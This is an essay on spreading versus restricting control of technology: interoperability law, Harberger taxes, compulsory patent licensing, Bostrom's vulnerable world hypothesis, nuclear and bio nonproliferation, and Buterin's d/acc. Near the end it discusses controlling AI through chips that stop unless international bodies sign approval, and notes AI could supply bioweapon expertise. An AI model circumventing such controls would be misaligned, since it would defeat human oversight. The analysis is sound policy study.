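The EU's Digital Markets Act applies a similar idea to software. It covers the largest platforms, including those of Apple, Google and Meta, and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. If another messaging service asks, WhatsApp must let that service's users exchange messages with its own. This duty first covered one-to-one chats, expanded to group chats in 2025, and will expand to calls in 2027. Few services have asked so far. WhatsApp's first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, are tiny, and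 Signal refused to connect because it did not want to lower its privacy standards.

In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must let other companies' devices use nine iPhone features, such as the quick pairing available to Apple's own headphones. Apple challenged the decision in court and withheld some new features from European customers. In January 2026 the Commission began a similar procedure to decide how Google must let rival AI assistants use Android features available to its own assistant, Gemini.

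These duties let competitors build products that work with a leader's product. A smartwatch maker gains a lot from that, but it still depends on Apple, which runs the system its watches connect to and answers its requests. The maker therefore needs a regulator who keeps paying attention.

### Connecting without permission

The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow uses the term adversarial interoperability for making a product that plugs into an existing product without permission from the existing product's maker. Compaq's copy of the IBM BIOS is an example. Buterin likes the approach because a social network's power over its users comes partly from its own app. An independent app could show them the same posts without advertisements or in a different order.

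It is harder to make a compatible version of a hosted service than of a machine, because the service's owner can change it to shut competitors out. IBM could not have done this to Compaq's IBM-compatible computers. In December 2023 a small company released Beeper Mini, an Android app that could send messages through Apple's iMessage. Apple blocked it within days by changing how its servers worked. Beeper found a way back in, Apple blocked that too, and Beeper soon gave up.

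The law can also hinder efforts to spread control. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had let people see several social networks in one place. The court found that the company had broken a law against computer hacking by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share their accounts.

Laws against breaking digital locks affect many more products. Section 1201 still applies in the United States. Its exemptions are reviewed every three years, and the latest round, in October 2024, added the repair of commercial kitchen equipment, such as restaurants' ice-cream machines. EU countries have similar bans under a 2001 directive. Canada adopted one in 2012, but since November 2024 it has allowed people to break locks to repair a product or make it work with another.

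*Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021) describes how a digital lock helped to hide a fraud. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during the test. On the road, one model emitted twenty times as much nitrogen oxide. The code was in every car, but section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act kept researchers from examining it without permission. They eventually got permission despite the car industry's objections. Volkswagen had to recall 11 million vehicles.

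Doctorow argued for repeal in a talk in Hamburg in December 2025. He pointed out that many countries adopted these laws because the United States demanded them in return for access to its market. Now that the United States charges them tariffs anyway, they have little reason to keep the laws. A country that repealed its ban could let local companies sell tools for unlocking phones, tractors and games consoles. Customers would save money, a new industry would grow, and American firms would lose some of their most profitable business. He also thinks that countries need such tools to protect themselves from remote shut-offs.

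He wants repeal rather than more exemptions because the American exemptions don't let anyone sell the tools that most owners would need. But a country that repealed its ban completely might breach a 1996 copyright treaty, which requires legal protection for the locks that authors use to enforce their rights. Such a country could probably still allow unlocking for repair and other uses that don't infringe copyright.

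The United States might also raise its tariffs further. Unlocking tools can't open a program that runs on someone else's computers, so repeal would help Deere owners more than it would help customers of hosted AI models.

### Making closed products more expensive

Buterin also suggests a charge on products based on how proprietary they are. His model is the EU's carbon border charge, under which importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay for the carbon dioxide released in making them. His version would also apply to domestic products and fall to zero if the maker shared its technology.

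Suppose the charge is 10 per cent of the price for a completely closed product, and proportionally less for a more open one. The maker of a completely closed tractor that sells for €50,000 pays €5,000. If it publishes its repair software and an official then scores the tractor as 40 per cent closed, it pays €2,000. A company that sells 1,000 tractors a year would save €3 million a year by publishing. It would publish if keeping the software secret were worth less to it than that saving, and would otherwise pay the full charge.

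Scoring openness would be difficult. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, but officials would have to decide how open a tractor is if its maker publishes the code and forbids changes. Manufacturers would also learn to get the best score while publishing as little useful information as possible.

A Harberger tax avoids some of this work by making owners value their own property. It is named after the economist Arnold Harberger, and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl developed the idea in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). Each owner declares a price, pays a yearly tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Owners therefore have a reason not to declare too high a price, which would raise their tax, or too low a price, which could force them to sell for less than the property is worth to them.

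In this example, a patent is worth $10 million to its owner, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a potential buyer appears. The buyer is equally likely to value the patent at any amount from nothing to $20 million. The table shows the best price for the owner if they look only one year ahead.

| Tax rate | Price the owner declares | Yearly tax | Chance of a sale that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
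| 0% | $15 million | $0 | 2.5% |
| 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | 5% |
| 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | 7.5% |

Without the tax, the owner asks for $15 million and turns away a buyer who would pay $12 million. With a 5 per cent tax, the owner declares what the patent is worth to it, and anyone who values the patent more can buy it. A 10 per cent tax is so heavy that the owner underprices the patent and may lose it to someone who values it less.

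A more serious problem for Buterin's purposes is that the patent goes to whoever will pay most, which may be the market leader. If a challenger's patent is worth $10 million to the challenger and $30 million to a dominant company that wants to keep its monopoly, the dominant company can buy it at the declared price without the challenger's consent, and the tax would then concentrate control.

A government could prevent this by requiring buyers to let everyone use the patent. Customers might then pool their money to buy it, though each would prefer to let the others pay. But the tax covers only what an owner can transfer, so the know-how of its engineers would stay with the company.

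### When governments opened the patents

Nobody has tried these two taxes on technology, but governments have forced companies to license their patents, and economists have studied the results. A compulsory licence lets others use an invention without the patent owner's consent. It mainly spreads permission to use the idea, since the patent has already described it.

The largest American case was the 1956 settlement with the Bell System, which made 7,820 patents free to use, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents outside the settlement. Over the first five years, citations rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 in total. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about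 6 per cent among large, old companies.

Bell's patents covered many fields because its laboratory did so much basic research, and 58 per cent had their main use outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues found that all of the increase came from those other fields and none from telecommunications equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's manufacturing arm made over 90 per cent of that equipment and sold it to Bell's own telephone companies. Bell's ban on outside equipment was still in force, so a rival had almost nobody to sell to, even with free use of every Bell patent.

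In the published version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the increase as lasting, again only outside telecommunications. Permission to use Bell's patents was enough in markets Bell did not control. In Bell's own market, competitors also needed the right to connect to its network, which the Carterfone ruling gave them twelve years later.

During the First World War, the United States confiscated the American patents of German companies. German firms led the world in organic chemistry and had received 70 per cent of American patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. From 1919, a foundation licensed many of the confiscated patents to American companies.

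*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. After the war, American inventors patented about 20 per cent more in the licensed fields, relative to the others. Better schools or higher tariffs could not easily explain the difference, because they affected all the fields. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such increase.

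The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. The German company BASF had left essential details out of its patent on making ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Moser and Voena also found that a licence held by Du Pont increased the company's inventions about four times as much as a licence held by another firm. That suggests Du Pont learned by making the products, which fits Polanyi's view of skill.

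Opening patents can therefore help followers catch up, but slowly, and mostly if they can sell what they make. A government that wants faster results would also have to open the market and spread the skill.

### The reward for inventing

The main objection to all these policies is that companies will invent less if they have to share the results. Suppose an invention costs $50 million to develop and earns $10 million a year until others copy it. If copying takes ten years, the inventor earns $100 million, ignoring interest. If a new policy cuts this to seven years, the inventor still earns $70 million, and followers catch up three years sooner. But if the policy cuts it to four years, the inventor would earn only $40 million, so nobody would develop the invention and followers would have nothing to copy.

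Drug companies often make this argument, since drugs cost a lot to develop and little to copy. World Trade Organization rules allow compulsory licences, usually after talks over a voluntary one have failed. Brazil issued one for an HIV drug in 2007, and Merck, which owned the patent, called this an "expropriation of intellectual property" that would hurt patients who needed new medicines.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, examined nearly 80,000 chemical patents that Germany granted on applications from 1900 to 1930. Losing patents in America does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. After 1918 they applied for about 28 per cent more patents in the fields where this had happened, relative to other fields. Some of these were minor patents that their owners soon let lapse, but even among the more valuable ones the increase was 17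 per cent.

Baten and colleagues think that new competitors pushed German companies to invent more, because the increase was largest in fields that had little competition before. However, patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918. German companies also kept their patents in Germany, and they could treat the seizure as a wartime event that was unlikely to happen again. By contrast, a permanent rule that every successful invention must be shared would change what inventors expect before they start.

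Bell is a weak test for a similar reason. It built less on its own patents after 1956, though other companies' gains outweighed the decline. But Bell was a regulated monopoly whose profits were tied to its costs, so it could keep funding a large laboratory whether or not its patents earned anything. A company that depended on one invention might have closed without patent income.

In Akcigit and Ates's model, people are best off with an intermediate amount of diffusion, so more of it helps or harms depending on how much there is already. If followers copy everything at once, leaders have no reason to invent. But most industries have a leader so far ahead that it has little reason to invent if followers can hardly copy at all.

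In their model of the American economy, calibrated to the years before 1980, more diffusion was an improvement. They estimate that diffusion has since fallen by 60 per cent, which makes moderate sharing rules less likely to go too far. But doubling the rate of diffusion would have been worth only 0.7 per cent more consumption over thirty years. That is a disappointing result for anyone who wants forced sharing mainly to make people richer, but Buterin wants it to prevent concentrated power, which the estimate leaves out.

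The objection is therefore strongest against rules that apply to new inventions in fields like medicine, where copying is cheap, and much weaker against rules that open up old patents, repair tools or connections to a dominant product. The 1956 settlement, which made Bell's existing patents free to use, is a sensible model for other old technology.

### Wealth taxes and dominant states

Buterin compares his approach with economist Thomas Piketty's proposed global wealth tax. Both aim to stop large fortunes from growing faster than everything else. In Buterin's example of a lead that widens from 2 to 2.02 in a year, a yearly tax of 1 per cent on the leader alone would hold the ratio at 2.

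Buterin prefers spreading the means of production to taxing wealth. A tax takes money from the leader after it has pulled ahead, whereas sharing technology can make followers more productive. He also argues that a wealth tax might restrain billionaires but would not restrain authoritarian governments.

The two policies address different kinds of power, though, and a country could adopt both. A billionaire who publishes all her company's software can still buy newspapers and pay for election campaigns. A wealth tax would reduce that kind of power, and governments have more experience valuing shares than measuring how closed a product such as a tractor is.

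Neither policy specifies who would compel a dominant state to comply. The FTC can take Deere to court, but no court can force a superpower to open its laboratories. Governments also protect their own leading companies. The American government originally sued to break up Bell, but settled for less after the Defense Department lobbied for the company, which it considered vital to national defence.

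Followers need no authority over the leader to change what their own laws protect. The United States was behind Germany in chemistry when it licensed German patents to American firms. Doctorow's proposal works the same way, since Canada doesn't need Washington's permission to stop punishing people who unlock American products. Changing the law can permit followers to use a technology, but it can't provide a catalyst, a chip or a hosted model that the leader refuses to supply.

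A small country that acts alone to limit concentrated power risks retaliation and can lose more than it gains. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over the tax.

Buterin proposes a coalition whose members would share core technologies with one another. A leading country could either join on the same terms or grow alone. By Forethought's reasoning about trade, the threat of exclusion works only if the coalition's economy is larger than the leader's. It could be very persuasive to a country with 30 per cent of world output, but a country with 60 per cent might welcome being left alone. The coalition would therefore have to form early, when the danger still looks remote and members have the most to gain from selling to the leader.

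### Products that limit their owners

Besides encouraging defensive technology, Buterin asks companies and developers to design products that give their owners less leverage, which they can do voluntarily. His main example is Lido, a service on Ethereum.

Ethereum relies on people who deposit its currency, ether, and run computers that check transactions. Anyone who controlled more than a third of the deposits could stop the network from making transactions final. Lido, which collects ether from people who don't want to run a computer themselves, held about 24 per cent of all deposits when Buterin wrote. He thinks people would worry much more about any other organisation with that share than they do about Lido.

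Lido divides the ether among dozens of operators, so no single company runs all the computers. People who hold a token called LDO vote on how Lido works. Since 2025, depositors have been able to delay a decision by locking up tokens worth 1 per cent of the ether in Lido. At 10 per cent, they can block it until everyone who wants to leave has withdrawn their ether. In Hart's terms, Lido's owners have given their customers part of the residual right of control.

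Critics of Lido accept that the operators are separate but point out that LDO holders still choose them. Danny Ryan, then a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, argued in 2022 that whoever picks the operators can pressure them, so a very large pool could act as one body even if it looked like many. That year LDO holders voted on whether to limit Lido's share of deposits, and more than 99 per cent of the votes were against a limit.

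That vote is a good reason not to rely on owners' restraint. The owners refused to limit Lido's growth but accepted a veto that makes depositors feel safer and so helps attract them. Buterin agrees that Lido should not hold all of Ethereum's deposits, whatever its safeguards. The veto belongs to Lido's depositors, and people who use Ethereum without depositing anything have no say in how large Lido becomes.

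## The risk that wider control brings wider harm

Spreading control of a technology also gives control to people who want to do harm. This hardly matters for a tractor's gearbox, but if a single holder could use a technology to kill millions, each new holder would add to the danger. A world with one dominant power might then be safer than one in which everybody had the means of mass destruction.

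### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. The bombs that followed needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

Szilard would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. The police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. In this story, spreading the idea also spreads control, because everyone already owns the materials.

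Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim that it is true.

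Some of the dangers he describes do not come from wide control. If a new technology let a nuclear power destroy all of a rival's weapons in a surprise attack, each side would be tempted to strike first, and limiting the technology to a few states would not help.

Of the four remedies Bostrom considers, stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little. Suppose 8,000 people, about one in a million, would use a new weapon. Suppose also that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation lies between 1 and 10,000 and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. There is then a 98 per cent chance that 8,000 attackers would be enough. Changing the motives of half of them would lower that chance only to 90 per cent.

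That leaves much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He estimated that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He notes that one superpower able to impose rules on everyone else would in theory provide enough global governance. His solution to the dangers of wide control could therefore be the concentrated power that Buterin fears. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect a despot from rebellion, but does not say whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

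Hanson doubted that small groups could do more damage than before, writing in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing it. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had also found no strong trend, partly because the heaviest weapons need large support teams. But the lack of a strong trend up to 2018 is weak evidence about AI, which could do some of a support team's work.

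### Adding up small risks

Suppose each of 1,000 holders of a dangerous technology has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one misuse is about 63 per cent.

| Number of holders | Yearly chance of misuse at 0.1% each | Yearly chance of misuse at 0.01% each |
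| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Making every holder ten times safer only makes up for having ten times as many of them.

The calculation assumes that holders act independently, but a war or a published set of instructions could affect them all at once. Suppose nobody misuses the technology in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each of the 1,000 holders has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Each holder's average yearly chance is still 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one misuse in a given year falls from 63 to 10 per cent, but the tenth year brings about ten misuses, which could overwhelm hospitals that would have coped with one.

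Holders also differ in how likely they are to attack. If 999 are harmless and one is certain to attack, the average risk is again 0.1 per cent, but a background check that caught that one person would prevent the attack. The calculation also leaves out failed attacks and holders who use the technology to protect others.

### How governments kept the bomb scarce

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Governments achieved this mainly by restricting materials and equipment, because the idea behind the weapons had already spread. Inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and supplier countries check who is buying enrichment machinery. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its poorly guarded uranium.

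Many people consider this a success. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a post about defensive technology, agrees that it has worked so far but thinks holding technology back can't work forever. It has already failed in some cases. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Restricting control also has drawbacks for those who go without it. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up about 1,900 Soviet strategic nuclear warheads in return for promises to respect its borders. It had never fully controlled them, because Moscow held the launch codes. Russia, which had made one of the promises, has since invaded Ukraine twice.

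Enriched uranium suits this kind of control because it is hard to make, easy to recognise and useless to most people. Other dangerous technologies share these traits only in part.

| Technology | What governments could restrict | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered diseases | Made-to-order DNA, dangerous samples | A tiny sample can multiply |
| Computer attacks | The most capable AI models, details of unrepaired flaws | Attackers need only ordinary computers |
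| Advanced AI | Chips, unpublished weights | Developers keep finding ways to use fewer chips, and nobody can recall published weights |

Biological weapons have been hard to make partly because they take practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Two years earlier it had sprayed anthrax from a roof in the city, but no one died because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could supply the missing expertise step by step. They reported in 2025 that some models without safeguards already did better than experts on many virology tests.

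Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Customers would get the product without controlling the equipment. Buterin dislikes this arrangement in software, but Bostrom suggests it here because it withholds control.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose generally spreading a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence recording where each one is and cameras to confirm it stays there. Chips might also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed their authorisation. That would give suppliers the same kind of control that was used to stop Deye's solar inverters.

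They want to keep the most dangerous uses of AI from terrorists and small hostile states, though they don't expect to keep AI from a rival superpower. They think restricting chips is the best way to do this because computing power largely determines what an AI can do. But AI has no known equivalent of the minimum amount of uranium a bomb needs, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading AI developers with far less computing power. Buterin expects that anything a supercomputer can do will probably run on a laptop five years later. Restricting chips would therefore delay dangerous uses of AI, perhaps by years, but it could not prevent them as reliably as restricting uranium prevents bombs.

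### Defence that everyone can own

Buterin calls his answer d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, here the ones that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. His examples include ventilation, pocket devices that detect viruses in the air, vaccines with published recipes, and software that mathematicians can prove secure.

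Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If cleaner air halves that number to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut the remaining spread by 40 per cent, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. These measures don't require anyone to find out who released the virus or to monitor what people do in their laboratories.

Defence also matters to Buterin for political reasons. He thinks that where attack is easy, people end up in constant conflict or under the rule of whoever is strongest. If he is right, spreading technologies that favour attack could concentrate power, which spreading control is supposed to prevent.

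The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, sympathised with an earlier version of d/acc but found that it didn't solve a key problem, which is that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. For example, a shop that cleans its air also protects its customers' families, who may never visit it. Buterin has since proposed new ways to fund such public goods. Nielsen also thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and cites asbestos and CFCs as examples. But a weapon is harder to give up than asbestos, because a country that secretly keeps it may gain power over the others.

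Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defence can win in biology or in critical infrastructure. Developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus. A browser that updates itself can stay ahead of attackers, but power grids and water plants often run software that nobody has updated for years, and an attacker needs only one flaw. Rapid progress in AI could make this worse. If AI finds new ways to attack every month while a country needs ten years to improve the ventilation in its buildings, the defences that d/acc proposes may arrive too late, even if they are the right ones to build.

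Buterin found this concern about time the most convincing objection to his first essay on d/acc. In response, he favoured legal liability for people who use, offer or develop AI. He would also make the owners of hacked equipment liable, to encourage them to secure it. If liability wasn't enough, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He therefore accepts some restrictions, but wants any limits to apply equally to everyone.

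### Restriction or resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and warn that drastic interventions could make things worse. According to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the same title, they consider it infeasible to stop AI from spreading and probably counterproductive to try.

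Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls non-proliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. A barrier with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year has a 65 per cent chance of failing within ten years. Four successive defences that each stop 60 per cent of attacks let through fewer than 3 per cent, but that again assumes they fail independently. If every attack that gets past one defence gets past all four, 40 per cent succeed.

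The criticism is less fair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who also recommend several layers of protection and see restriction as a way to gain time for measures such as stockpiling protective equipment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also favour a broad range of defences and describe resilience as the most neglected. The two sides differ mainly over how much time restriction can gain and whether governments would use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments neglect resilience because it requires better everyday policymaking, whereas rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to resort to harsher, less effective measures.

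The case for resilience is stronger if dangerous uses of AI spread slowly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If it is right, the case for relying on restriction is weaker too, since a chokepoint that delays attackers by six months is of little use to a water company that needs six years to replace its software.

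### Comparing the two dangers

| | Many people can do catastrophic harm | One actor, or a few, control the technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can people undo it? | They can't take back a published recipe, but they may recover from an attack | They can leave a company, but perhaps not a world government |
| Who suffers? | Anyone, especially where hospitals are weak and software is old | Opponents, and customers and countries that depend on the controller |
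| Who would hold the power to restrict? | Usually governments and companies that already have the technology | Courts and voters, or a coalition of other states |

A government can't make people forget a secret once it is published, but restriction may also be hard to reverse, because the people who hold the secret may refuse to give it up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates disasters that civilisation can recover from and permanent ones, which include a lasting loss of human influence that could come gradually and leave people prosperous. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed roughly half its people, although an engineered disease could be worse.

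Small yearly risks also add up when there is only one holder. If a world authority had a 2 per cent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, its chance of doing so within 50 years would be 64 per cent. The 2 per cent here and the 0.1 per cent in the earlier example are both assumptions. Nobody knows the real figures, so arithmetic can't show which danger is greater.

The holders of a restricted technology can also cause the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, years after the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Buterin expects governments to exempt their armed forces from AI safety rules, and he considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

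### Narrow limits, delays and shared keys

A society can share most of a technology and withhold only the dangerous part. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable in virology as an expert. Companies could still let virologists use such models after checking who they are, and a farmer or a hospital would remain free to run most open models. But models are general, so one good enough at biology to help design vaccines may also meet the ban's threshold. Whoever set that threshold would then have much control over who could do medical research without permission.

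Delaying publication is a milder restriction. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their cryptographic discoveries for a similar reason. A delay works well if everyone knows when it will end and what the defenders have to do before then. Without an end date, it becomes secrecy, which also protects the leader's commercial advantage.

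Several bodies could also share control. Buterin suggests building industrial AI chips so that they stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, all sign an approval every week. The same signatures would keep every chip running, so a government couldn't approve its own machines and shut down a rival's. Consumer devices would be exempt.

Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign, and could demand a lot in return for its signature, like the coal mine in Hart's example. The chips could also stop by accident. If each body independently signed in 99 per cent of weeks, they would stop for about one and a half weeks a year. If only two of the three signatures were required, they would stop about once in 65 years, but a body that saw a disaster coming could no longer pause them by itself.
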